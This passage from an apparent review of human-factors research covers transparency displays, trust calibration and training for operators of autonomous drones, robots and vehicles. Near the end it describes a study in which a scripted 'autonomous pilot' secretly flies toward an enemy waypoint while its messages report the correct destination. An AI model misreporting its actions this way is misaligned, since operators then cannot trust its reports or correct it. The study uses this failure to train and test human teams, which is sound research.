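| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the machine's reasons made people better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Adding a line about uncertainty hardly affected how they treated good plans but made them much better at rejecting bad ones, probably because it gave them something specific to doubt. They took no longer to decide.

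An organisation that looks only at how often operators choose correctly could underestimate the value of displaying uncertainty. Suppose the software is right on 90 missions out of 100 and the same rates hold. Operators make the right choice on 85 missions with reasons alone and on 88 with uncertainty added. The number of wrong plans they carry out falls from 3.3 to 1.9, a cut of more than 40%.

One limitation of this experiment is that the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. In real machines, both can be wrong at once. If a screen on Lion Air flight 610 had displayed MCAS's reason for pushing the nose down, it would have shown a false reading of a high angle of attack. The crew would have needed to see that the two sensors disagreed.

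Adding information can also make operators' decisions worse. Bhaskara reviewed the first five studies that varied transparency, including Mercado's. In another of the five, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the message gave the reason for the change, dense fog in the area, than when it only recommended the change. The improvement disappeared when the message also said that the fog report was an hour old.

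The age of the report mattered because fog can clear in an hour. But participants had to work out themselves what an hour implied, and Wright and colleagues thought the extra line had created ambiguity. Wording such as "Fog reported an hour ago, may have cleared" might have worked better, though that is a guess.

Wright's team found something similar in an earlier experiment on routing a squad of soldiers with a robot. Participants used less fuel when the display gave reasons than when it gave only the basic routes. They used more fuel when the display added forecasts than when it gave reasons alone. Battery use didn't differ.

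Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, conclude from the convoy research that succinct explanations reduce misuse and superfluous information hurts performance. The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help a designer much, because superfluous information is easiest to identify afterwards. Mercado's line about fog helped people reject bad advice, while Wright's line about the age of the report undid an improvement, even though both concerned how far to believe a recommendation.

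The unclear average effect is therefore not very surprising. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in University of Toronto research published in 2023 and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Displays may still make a difference, because the average can be near zero if some help and others get in the way. Later experiments on planning for uncrewed vehicles are more favourable. Taken together, they show that people use advice more accurately, and no more slowly, with fuller displays.

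### Awareness and workload

A display can also change how well people follow the situation, or how hard they must work to follow it, without changing their choices. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, measured both with a simulated ground robot that moves with an infantry squad. Three groups of 15 students watched the robot follow a fixed path through six scenarios.

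The first group saw four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map that marked where shelling, terrain or radio conditions would help or hinder the robot. The third group saw all of this, plus icons for the robot's expected state at the end of the route and faded zones where the information was uncertain.

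During each scenario the experimenters asked questions about what was going on. On a question about why one of the robot's resources had fallen, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues dropped that question from the comparison of all three groups because the first group's screen didn't contain the answer. On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%, with no significant differences between groups on any question. Workload ratings were also close, at 38, 37 and 41 out of 100.

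Participants' answers about which parts of the screen they had found useful were more telling. Eleven people in the second group named the zones, but only three did in the third group, which had the same zones. Twelve people in the third group named the basic status icons, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. The extra material seems to have made people fall back on the simplest thing on the screen. The groups were small, and Boyce and colleagues say their results are best treated as a pilot study. They also didn't ask participants what the robot would do next, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the forecasts helped anyone predict it.

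A later study in the same robot project did test participants on projected outcomes. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose results Bhaskara summarises, found that people who saw forecasts as well as the robot's reasons scored higher on questions about its reasoning and about outcomes than people who saw only the reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. Some of the benefit may reflect memory, since participants had just seen the predicted outcome on the screen.

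Three studies in Bhaskara's review measured workload, and none found that transparency changed it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, has since found a large effect, in the direction its researchers did not expect. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once in a simple simulator: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload and could take over a job when the load got too high. Each aviator used both a display that showed the software's state and reasons and a terser one. In half the sessions the software asked before taking over, and in the other half it took over without asking.

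The fuller display raised the aviators' workload, although Vogl and colleagues had predicted a reduction. It also made the aviators worse at monitoring and at managing the four tasks together. They understood and anticipated the situation better with the terse display. The fuller display had no significant effect on trust.

The difference from Mercado's results probably comes from what people were doing when the explanation appeared. Mercado's participants were choosing between two plans, so reading the reasons was part of the task. The aviators already had four things to attend to, and the explanation added a fifth. Whether the software asked before taking over a task affected their understanding more than the choice of display did, presumably because an aviator who has just agreed to hand over the fuel tanks knows that the software is managing them.

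Showing operators the situation may sometimes be more useful than showing them the machine's reasoning about it. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the proposed trajectory. Some also saw the conditions: the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the entry angle. Participants gave their own answer, saw the software's, and could then change their minds.

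People's first answers matched the software's mostly 60% to 85% of the time without the conditions, and 80% to 95% of the time with them. Final agreement was about 90% in every group, because the people who knew less caught up by switching to the software's answer. Switching was always correct here because the software never made a mistake. Srivastava and colleagues interpret it as over-reliance, which is plausible, but only an experiment that includes wrong advice could confirm that.

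### What people say about trust

Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, operators ought to trust it less. But researchers often treat a rise in trust as a good sign. Boyce and colleagues predicted a rise and concluded that easy-to-understand displays increased trust, but their evidence is thin. On a scale from 11 to 77, average trust in the second group rose from 57.2 to 60.7 over the session, while it fell slightly in the other two groups, and no two groups differed significantly. A second questionnaire, on trust in robots, showed the same pattern, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

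The other studies differ on which information raises trust. Mercado's participants trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display, which included uncertainty, than with the plans alone. In Selkowitz's study, forecasts raised trust, but the gain was no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty.

In Wright's convoy experiment, operators accepted wrong advice least often when the message included a short reason. They also gave that version the lowest trust and usability ratings of the three, so an organisation that chose its display by surveying operators would have rejected it.

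Trust also depends on how well the machine performs, whatever its screen shows. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the last study in the squad-robot project. Participants watched simulated soldiers and a robot go through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread an event and responded incorrectly. The robot always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

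People who saw the robot make an error trusted it less and rated it less reliable, with or without the additional logic. Their ratings recovered slowly when the robot made no more errors, and they stayed less confident in their own judgement of it. The additional logic raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

Every participant received reasons, so the study compared some explanation with more of it and doesn't show that explanations are useless. Trusting a robot less after watching it fail is also sensible. An explanation of an error is useful when it helps the operator predict where the next one will probably occur. If the robot mistakes smoke for fog, an operator who understands this should trust it less around smoke and about the same everywhere else. A single rating of the robot can't show whether the operator made that distinction.

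### How much to show, and when

According to Hawley, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. At 240 words a minute, reading a 30-word explanation takes seven and a half seconds. For decisions this fast, operators must learn the explanation beforehand, and the screen should show only the current values. "Missile-like profile, no reply, tracked for 8 seconds" is enough only for someone who learned in class that the label can change as the track develops.

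Designers can decide what to put on the screen by writing the explanation in full and then deleting whatever a trained operator already knows. For example, "The drone will go home when its battery reaches 25%, and the battery is now at 41%" becomes "Battery 41/25". The course and the display then depend on each other, so the organisation can't safely cut a lesson without checking which lines on the screen relied on it. The course should also teach operators to read uncertainty. Chen and colleagues recommend specialised training in this, particularly for very high and very low probabilities.

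A 2012 US Defense Department directive, which Barnes and colleagues quote, requires the interfaces of autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give traceable feedback on system status. A designer could arguably meet that wording with level 1 information alone.

Vogl and colleagues recommend a terse display by default, with fuller explanations in selected phases of flight or when the pilot asks for them. Chen and colleagues point out that when figures are hidden in menus, the operator has to remember them once the menu closes. A figure that the operator needs to compare with something else should therefore stay on the screen, while a long account of why the drone chose its search pattern can be opened with a button.

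Another problem with explanations on request is that people ask for them when something looks odd, but bad advice often looks fine. If the drone's route depends on a six-hour-old weather report, the operator has no reason to ask for an explanation. The system therefore has to show, without being asked, anything that could reveal bad advice.

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. In the experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, the robot's apology or explanation restored trust only when it came just before people chose whether to follow it. Designers could use this timing to get explanations noticed, but a reassuring sentence also does the most harm at the moment of decision.

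Designers can check a message by asking whether it would read differently if the advice were bad. "Navigation problem resolved, please follow" could appear above a good route or a bad one. "Position last confirmed 40 seconds ago" gives people a reason to hesitate when they should.

The order of events in the Mars experiment is also worth copying when there is time. Operators see the situation and commit to an answer before the machine's recommendation appears, so they can compare it with their own. This suits mission planning, but there is no time for it when a missile is approaching. Long explanations of what the machine did and why can usually wait for the debrief, when operators are no longer flying.

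### Signs that a display is failing

Slower decisions are the easiest sign to measure. In one of the two experiments in the squad-routing study by Wright's team, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display showed more than the basic routes. The organisation can run the same scenarios with the old and new displays and compare decision times separately for right and wrong recommendations. An operator who pauses over a bad plan is using the display properly. If operators slow down on every plan and choose no better, they are spending time on information that they don't use. Their other duties need timing as well, because one drawback of the fuller display for Vogl's aviators was worse monitoring.

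Acceptance of wrong advice is more serious and harder to see in ordinary use. If the machine is wrong on one mission in 50, an operator meets about four wrong recommendations in 200 missions. At Mercado's rates, that operator would reject an average of 2.7 of them with one display and 3.2 with the better one, a difference too small to detect in so few cases. Trainers therefore have to plant enough errors in a simulator to get a stable rate. Some of these errors should come with a false explanation, such as one based on a faulty sensor, because a display that helps people when its information is accurate may mislead them when it isn't. If trust scores and acceptance of planted errors both rise, that would be a reason to withdraw the display.

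The last sign is that operators get no better at predicting the machine. Bhaskara noted that none of the five studies had directly tested whether transparency improved people's mental models, so good results on the other measures don't settle this. The test has to hide the forecast, because otherwise it only measures whether operators can read it. A trainer could hide the level 3 line at 14:04 and ask when the drone will head home if it starts using battery twice as fast. It can use 16 more points of battery before heading home, at two a minute, so the answer is 14:12. An operator who says 14:20 has remembered the forecast without learning the rule.

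## Teaching the criteria before practice

A line such as "Battery 41/25" helps only operators who have already learned the rule behind it. An instructor can state that rule or show the machine in situations that reveal it. The instructor can also leave out the machine's reasoning and teach operators when to overrule the machine. Researchers have tried all three approaches on people, mostly in driving simulators, image tasks and small grid games.

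### Telling people the criteria

Trainees usually arrive with some idea of how a machine decides. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that people expect machines to act like people. Their example is a passenger in a self-driving car on a windy day, beside a truck wavering in its lane. A human driver would change lanes, but the car's software keeps it in the middle of its lane unless there is a specific obstacle. The passenger decides that the car has missed the danger and takes over, perhaps steering into something the car had detected.

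Dubrow and Orvis suggest training people in perspective-taking, deliberately looking at a situation from another's point of view. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test the training. The passenger would first need some facts about the car, because someone who imagines being the car without knowing its lane rule will just imagine a person driving.

The easiest way to teach operators a machine's decision criteria is to state them. In *Does training improve users' mental models about adaptive cruise control?*, Hungund, Pai and Pradhan (2024) start from evidence that drivers know too little about their cars' assistance systems and have poor mental models of them. They add that earlier studies suggest training helps.

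Omissions from the lesson also matter. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The realistic description covered all the potential failures, the idealised one mentioned none, and the wrong one included failures that never occurred. Everyone then used the same system to drive the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator, three times within six weeks.

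| Description | Mental model over the drives | Trust over the drives |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The other groups moved towards this group's model | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | Moved towards the realistic group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Wrong | Moved towards the realistic group's, as the invented failures tended to drop out | Rose steadily from a lower start |

All three groups drove the same system, so the idealised group probably lost trust because they encountered failures that nobody had told them about. Drivers who knew about the failures in advance went on to trust the system more. An organisation that plays down a machine's limits to gain operators' trust may therefore reduce it.

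Drivers forgot the invented failures because nothing on the road reminded them, which is the more worrying result for anyone who teaches rare hazards. They would presumably forget a true warning about a rare situation in the same way, since a driver who has never met the situation can't tell it from an invented one. If so, operators will forget the warnings about rare events first, and instructors will have to repeat those warnings or stage the events.

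Explaining why a machine errs can also make people trust it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they were told why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

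An operator can know why an aid makes errors without knowing how often to expect them. Suppose an aid mistakes tree shadows for people. A student who learns only this may excuse the mistakes as understandable. If the student also learns that the aid is wrong on half the slides with long shadows, they know which slides to check.

A machine that weighs several factors against each other is harder to describe. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, list ways to explain a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of factors. An instructor can state every factor and weight, state only the most important ones, merge several into a broader concept, or show the robot's behaviour instead. Sanneman and Shah expected statements to work better for simple machines and behaviour for complicated ones, because even a trainee who knows every weight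 may be unable to turn the weights into a plan. They propose an experiment to test this but report no results.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) cites a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

Sanneman and Shah also propose four ways to check what trainees have learned. Trainees can describe how the robot decides, pick the relevant factors from a list and weight them, choose the best of several paths, or produce the best path themselves. The proposed score for the first two methods measures only whether trainees name the right factors and rank them in the right order, so the last two are needed as a check. In the route example, someone who believes the vehicle counts a rough minute as 400 ordinary ones would get full marks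 for naming both factors and ranking them correctly, but would wrongly expect the vehicle to sit in the roadworks for hours.

### Showing chosen demonstrations

An instructor can let trainees work out a weight from the vehicle's choices. In the route example, the ordinary mornings showed only that w, the weight on rough ground, is above 2.5. On a morning when roadworks stretch B to 37 minutes, the vehicle takes A, whose cost is now the lower of the two, so

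20 + 5w < 37 + w, which means w < 4.25.

From two well-chosen mornings, a learner can infer that the weight is between 2.5 and 4.25. This is inverse reinforcement learning again, done by a person. Machine teaching is the reverse problem, in which a teacher who already knows the weights looks for a few examples from which a learner could infer them.

To choose the next example, the teacher has to consider what the trainee might believe. Suppose a trainee who has watched the ordinary mornings might think the weight is 3, 4, 6 or 10. The table shows which route the trainee would predict under each belief as the roadworks get worse. The real vehicle takes the routes in the row for 4.

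| Believed weight | B takes 30 minutes | B takes 35 | B takes 37 | B takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | B | A |
| 10 | B | B | B | B |

The teacher always picks the situation in which the machine's actual choice rules out the most of what the trainee might still believe. Another ordinary morning would not help, because the trainee would expect B whichever weight they believed. The 50-minute morning would rule out only the weight of 10. The teacher shows the 37-minute morning first, because the vehicle takes A, which rules out both 6 and 10. The 35-minute morning then separates the two remaining weights, 3 and 4.

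Lee and colleagues wrote software that does this for a delivery robot. The robot's penalty for driving through mud is three times its penalty for one move. In the first demonstration, it makes two extra moves to avoid the mud. A viewer can tell from this that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is, and might expect the robot to take almost any detour to avoid it. The second demonstration shows a layout where avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, and the robot drives straight through. To find such layouts, the software samples many penalty weights the viewer could have in mind, works out the path the robot would take under each one, and selects the demonstration that rules out the largest share of them.

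An older method compared the robot's path with versions that differed by a single move. Some of those versions made no sense, such as one in which the robot avoided mud early in the trip but drove through it later. People learn little from seeing such a path ruled out, because nobody expected the robot to take it.

In the user study, Lee and colleagues showed 216 people recruited online five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid worlds. Abstract shapes replaced mud and batteries so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Participants then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts per world. On the hardest layouts, people whose demonstrations took account of their likely beliefs got 44% right, compared with 37% for the older method. On the easiest, they got 83% right, compared with 90%. There was no reliable difference overall, and the new method took more mental effort.

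The loss on easy layouts seems to have come from teaching too much at once. Half the participants saw the robot's trade-offs introduced gradually, for example mud against distance first, then recharging against distance, then all three. Among people who saw the more surprising demonstrations, those taught in the gradual order got 91% of the easy layouts right, compared with 75% for the others. Averaged over both methods and all layouts, the gradual order made no significant difference. Instructors who use surprising examples would do well to introduce one trade-off at a time.

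The same calculation also predicted which layouts people would find hard. A layout should be harder when fewer of the trainee's likely beliefs give the right answer. In the table, three of the four beliefs give the right answer for the 35-minute morning and only two do for the 37-minute morning, so the 37-minute morning is the harder question. Participants answered correctly on 86% of the layouts that the software rated easy, 71% of the middle ones and 40% of the hard ones.

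### What viewers conclude from too few examples

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people the driving style of a simulated car. The formula for that style had five terms, including closeness to the other car, turning and the square of the car's acceleration, so reciting it to a passenger would not work. They instead used demonstrations drawn from 21,216 motorway situations. Most of these situations reveal little about the car's style, because cautious and aggressive styles look the same on a clear road.

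When the software assumed a viewer with perfect reasoning, it chose just one demonstration. One was enough in theory, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path, but people can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of a less exact viewer. The best one assumed that people can't tell apart two paths that run close together.

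After watching, participants picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and stated their confidence. Those taught with the best inexact model scored significantly higher than those taught with the perfect one. This comparison slightly favors the inexact model, because Huang and colleagues chose it from several models after seeing how each performed. Participants taught with it did not score significantly higher than those shown eight situations picked at random.

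The researchers found a reason in the pattern of mistakes. The car could merge in front of another vehicle or slow down and merge behind it, depending on the traffic. People who had seen only one of these manoeuvres assumed the car would always do it, and they did worse at predicting the other than people who had seen neither. The number of demonstrations made no difference to scores (correlation 0.03). When the software also showed every manoeuvre, people did score higher than the random group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05), before any correction for the number of comparisons.

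The observer in the route example made the same kind of mistake. An instructor who shows the drone flying home at 25% battery should also show it still searching at 27%.

### Checking during the lesson

Demonstrations chosen in advance work only if trainees draw the conclusions the teacher expects. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests to check whether they do. After each short lesson, the trainee predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the software shows the right path beside the trainee's, gives another demonstration aimed at that mistake, and sets a new test. If the trainee fails again, the software keeps setting tests with feedback until the trainee gets one right. It also updates its estimate of what the trainee believes after every answer.

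The study compared three groups of 68 people. The first saw only demonstrations, the second also got tests and feedback, and the third got all of these plus lessons. All three had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the third group's training wasn't simply a longer course.

Lee and colleagues scored each prediction by its regret, which is how much worse the predicted path is than the best path under the robot's own criteria. Small errors therefore count less than large ones. In the route example, a trainee who predicts B when it takes 37 minutes has picked a route with a cost of 41 when the best route has a cost of 40, so the regret is 1. If B takes 60 minutes, the same prediction has a regret of 24.

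| Group | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Tests and feedback added | 0.29 |
| Tests, feedback and extra lessons | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full treatment than with demonstrations alone. Most of the gain came from the harder of the two grid worlds, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study can't show how much of the benefit depends on the extra lessons. That group's lower usability ratings suggest that they found the harder world more frustrating to learn, and some wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

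Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the three groups, so an instructor who asked each group whether they understood would probably have heard similar answers.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a master's-style test of two classroom techniques, used the same kind of lesson.

Thirty-nine people took part. Some only predicted the robot's path, some also explained their prediction in writing, and some first corrected a wrong path. The wrong paths were mistakes that many people had made in the 2024 study, such as cutting through mud because they underestimated the penalty for crossing it. An organisation could collect its own trainees' wrong predictions for the same purpose.

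Thirty participants came back a day or so later for a second test. The two groups that wrote explanations had improved slightly, while the group that only made predictions had got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Five of the 13 people in the explanation-only group did not return, compared with two of the 14 in the prediction-only group, and those who came back may have been more motivated. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

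### Rules for when to overrule the machine

Operators can also use rules about failures, such as the one about the drone over trees, to decide when to overrule a machine. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that finds such rules and teaches them in a short introductory course. Each rule is an instruction to use or ignore the machine's answer in a group of similar cases.

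The software selects rules by how much they would improve on what people already do. Suppose the search drone misses 20 victims in 50 searches over trees, but operators already distrust it there and send people on foot in 18 of those 20 cases. A rule about trees could save at most two more victims. If the drone misses 10 in 50 over snow and operators catch none of them, a rule about snow could save ten, so it is more useful to teach even though the drone performs worse over trees. To make this calculation, an organisation needs records of when operators rely on the machine as well as when it fails.

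A language model then describes each group of cases. Its first description is often too broad, so the software looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that fit it badly. The model uses both to revise the description. In one example, the first description was of highways at night in various weather. It left out the absence of traffic, so the model changed it to clear, uncongested highways at night.

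Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on people who had to say whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. The machine was right 78% of the time and people on their own 72%. Trainees first saw a card with these figures and a breakdown by type of image. For example, the machine's accuracy was 90% with more than five lights but only 62% with one to four. In each lesson, trainees judged a photo with the machine's answer in view and found out whether they or the machine had been right. They then read the rule and looked through more photos it covered. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

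The course improved the accuracy of people working with the machine by 5.2% compared with no course. It had no effect in a second task, which used multiple-choice questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Showing people the recommendations during that task, without the course, made them do worse.

One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can see whether a photo shows a busy street, but it is harder to tell which kinds of question a language model will get wrong. People who ignore the machine's answer also need a better one of their own. They can look again at a blurred photo, but someone who doesn't know the law or chemistry in a question can't work out the answer alone.

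Writing the rules for people is worthwhile if the rules are accurate. In an earlier study by the same team, participants had to describe for themselves when the machine did badly. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better on the task than the others.

No experiment described here compares statements, demonstrations and error rules on the same machine, and the three methods suit different parts of a machine. An instructor can state the drone's battery rule in one sentence. The weight its route planner gives to rough ground is worth stating and then demonstrating with examples on either side of the point where the planner switches routes. Perhaps nobody can say what the victim detector responds to, in which case an error rule about trees is the best available lesson, though it won't help the operator predict where the drone will fly next.

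### The case for training instinct

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, a War on the Rocks article, Ryseff (2024) thinks much of this effort is misdirected. He wants training to focus on "the instinctive brain instead of the reasoning brain". He argues that people are good at picking up patterns in behaviour without trying, so soldiers should get to know prototype machines as they would a human teammate, by working with them repeatedly in realistic exercises.

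He argues against explanations by citing experiments in which people who saw them deferred to the machine more often without getting more answers right. He gives two reasons. The first is that people assume by default that others are telling the truth, and a machine shows none of the usual signs of deception. The second is that an explanation describes how the machine reached its answer, which he says doesn't help people who don't know how to reach the right one and isn't needed by people who do.

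Mozannar and colleagues read the research in much the same way, and this reading matches what Dzindolet and colleagues found about unwarranted trust. But two points weaken Ryseff's second reason. First, Mercado's participants rejected more bad plans when the display gave reasons and uncertainty, so people who know something, but not enough, can use an explanation. Second, the argument concerns explanations of single answers, which operators use to judge whether the machine is right. An operator who wants to predict the machine needs to know how it reaches its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

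Some of the evidence suggests that operators can learn from experience without being taught the criteria explicitly. Huang and colleagues say that users need only an implicit grasp of the trade-offs a robot makes, and their participants learned from examples without seeing the formula. In the cruise-control study, people who started with a bad description of the system corrected their mental models by driving. And if the Patriot crew really had less than ten seconds, they had no time to work through a formula.

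Huang's participants easily picked up a pattern, but it was the wrong one when they had seen only one manoeuvre. Ordinary exercises will give operators a lot of similarly lopsided experience unless someone who knows the criteria chooses the situations. Ryseff also says that human instincts about working with AI often lead people astray, but he would correct this by building better mental models through practice, so he disagrees less about the goal than about how to reach it.

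Narayan's thesis has the most direct evidence, though limited, on how people reason when they predict well. Two coders sorted 363 written explanations from 25 participants. Fifteen participants mostly wrote about trade-offs, for example that a detour to a recharging point was not worth the distance, and they generally predicted the robot better than the rest. Only two people mostly copied what they had seen ("I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously"), so the comparison is fragile. People who reason about trade-offs may also be better at the task for other reasons, and having to write down their reasons may make people reason more than usual.

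None of these studies put trainees under the kind of time pressure Ryseff has in mind. In a fair test, two groups would train for the same number of hours with the same machine, but one would spend part of that time learning the criteria. Both groups would then have ten seconds to predict what the machine would do in situations new to them. Until that has been tested, it is probably best to teach the criteria first and briefly. The lesson on route B takes two mornings' worth of examples, and the crew will need the hours of practice either way.

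## Practising with the machine, including its failures

An operator who has learned the drone's rules in class hasn't yet had to apply them while answering the radio and watching the battery run down. Ordinary flying gives little practice at this because most flights go well, so trainers have to stage flights in which something goes wrong.

Lyons and colleagues propose scenario-based training as the practical half of their two-part approach. They suggest scaffolding, in which beginners get a lot of help with easy tasks and less help as the tasks get harder. They also cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies, which found that people's performance dropped most after a breakdown when the machine had been carrying out the actions itself. This is a reason to include failures in training, and operators of the most capable machines may need the most practice at handling them.

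### Building the runs

To design practice runs, a trainer needs the points at which the drone's choice changes: 80% detector confidence, three minutes of hovering, and 25% battery, which it uses at a point a minute. Five runs from different stages of a course might look like this:

| Run | Situation | What the drone will do | Help for the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One minute into a hover, detector steady at 60%, battery 70% | Move on in two minutes | Full display, instructor explains the rule |
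| 2 | One minute into a hover, detector steady at 78%, battery 26% | Go home in one minute | Forecast hidden, instructor gives hints |
| 3 | As run 2, but over another field at dusk, battery 28% | Move on in two minutes | Forecast hidden, no hints |
| 4 | Battery gauge stuck at 40%, 80 minutes after take-off on a full battery | Keep searching | As run 3, with radio calls to answer |
| 5 | Starting a hover at 90 metres over trees, victim below, detector steady at 30% | Move on after three minutes, leaving the victim | As run 4 |

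In run 2, two of the drone's goals conflict. A trainee who thinks of the drone as a rescuer will expect it to stay, because the detector shows a very high probability that someone is there, but the drone leaves. In run 3, the drone has two more points of battery and finishes its hover. The scenery also changes, because a trainee who has only seen the drone turn back over the east field may associate the turn with the field.

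Run 4 is a degraded condition, in which the drone applies its rule correctly to a false reading, much as MCAS did. The trainee can detect the error by checking the clock, since 80 minutes of flying should have left 20%, and then has to recall the drone. In run 5 the drone fails even though nothing is broken, because its detector is poor at finding people under trees.

A real course would put several runs between these, so that trainees meet one new difficulty at a time. If a single run introduces a new rule, hides the forecast and adds radio calls, the trainer can't tell which change caused a wrong answer.

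The radio calls belong in the course because people check a machine less when they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the machine for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Complacency is therefore unlikely to appear when a trainee supervises one drone and has nothing else to do.

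The course also needs plenty of runs in which nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a trainee could score well by predicting a failure every time.

### Predicting first, then finding out why

Before each important action, the trainer pauses the simulator and the trainee writes down what the drone will do next, when, and which rule will cause it. For run 2, a full answer is "goes home in about a minute, because the battery reaches 25%". A trainee who writes "goes home, because it hasn't found anybody" has the right action for the wrong reason and will probably get run 3 wrong.

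Writing predictions down stops trainees from believing afterwards that they had known all along what the machine would do. The trainer should also pause the simulator when nothing unusual is about to happen, because otherwise trainees can tell from the pause that something is.

In the debrief, the trainer replays the run beside the drone's log, which records what the drone registered and which rule selected the action. The trainer can then ask how much the situation would have to change for the drone to act differently. In run 2, a change of about one percentage point of battery charge would be enough, and the trainer can show this immediately by rerunning the scene at 28%. For run 4, the trainer shows the stuck gauge and asks what else on the screen could have revealed it.

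If the trainee applies the rule correctly and the drone does something different, the trainer should send the log to the engineers rather than invent an explanation.

This programme combines findings from several studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment supports having trainees predict what the machine will do and then correcting them, at least in small grid worlds. The evidence on practising with failures comes from separate experiments, which measured different things and did not all produce the expected results.

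### Teams with an autonomous pilot

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of preparing people to work with an autonomous teammate. Thirty teams, each with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, flew a simulated drone to photograph targets and communicated by text. The pilot was a researcher in another room who followed a script and could produce failures on cue. The navigators and photographers, 60 volunteers in all, believed that the pilot was a computer program.

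Photographing a target required a fixed exchange of messages. The navigator told the pilot about the target and the route restrictions, the pilot and photographer agreed on height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

Every team had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, with ten teams in each version of the training:

- Control training covered the basic task.
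- Coordination training also showed people what information their teammates had and encouraged them to share their own. In the practice mission the pilot set an example by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds, compared with 60 in the other versions.
- Calibration training warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that people would have to persist with it. In the practice mission it was slow to answer, and a researcher told the team to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

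The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, and the other four had two failures each. Some failures were the pilot's, such as repeatedly asking for information that people had already sent, or using the wrong speed and height for the target. In a simulated hijacking, the pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while its messages reported the correct destination. Other failures were in the equipment, such as screens going blank or the photographer losing the ability to message the pilot. Johnson and colleagues left one mixed failure out of the analysis.

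| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better than control | No better than control |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No better than control | No better than control |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better than control | No significant difference from either group |
| Sending information without waiting for a request | More than both other groups | No better than control |
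| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference from control | Higher than both other groups |
| Trust on an eight-question scale | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with the pilot's failures, but neither happened. They hadn't predicted the main benefit they found, which was that coordination training helped teams overcome the pilot's failures. The statistical evidence for this benefit is moderate (p = 0.024) and comes from ten teams per group, each of which met three such failures. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

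A likely explanation is that two of the pilot's three failures ended once people had given it accurate information often enough. Teams in the habit of sending information early would do this anyway. They could end these failures without working out what was wrong with the pilot, so their success is weak evidence that they understood it.

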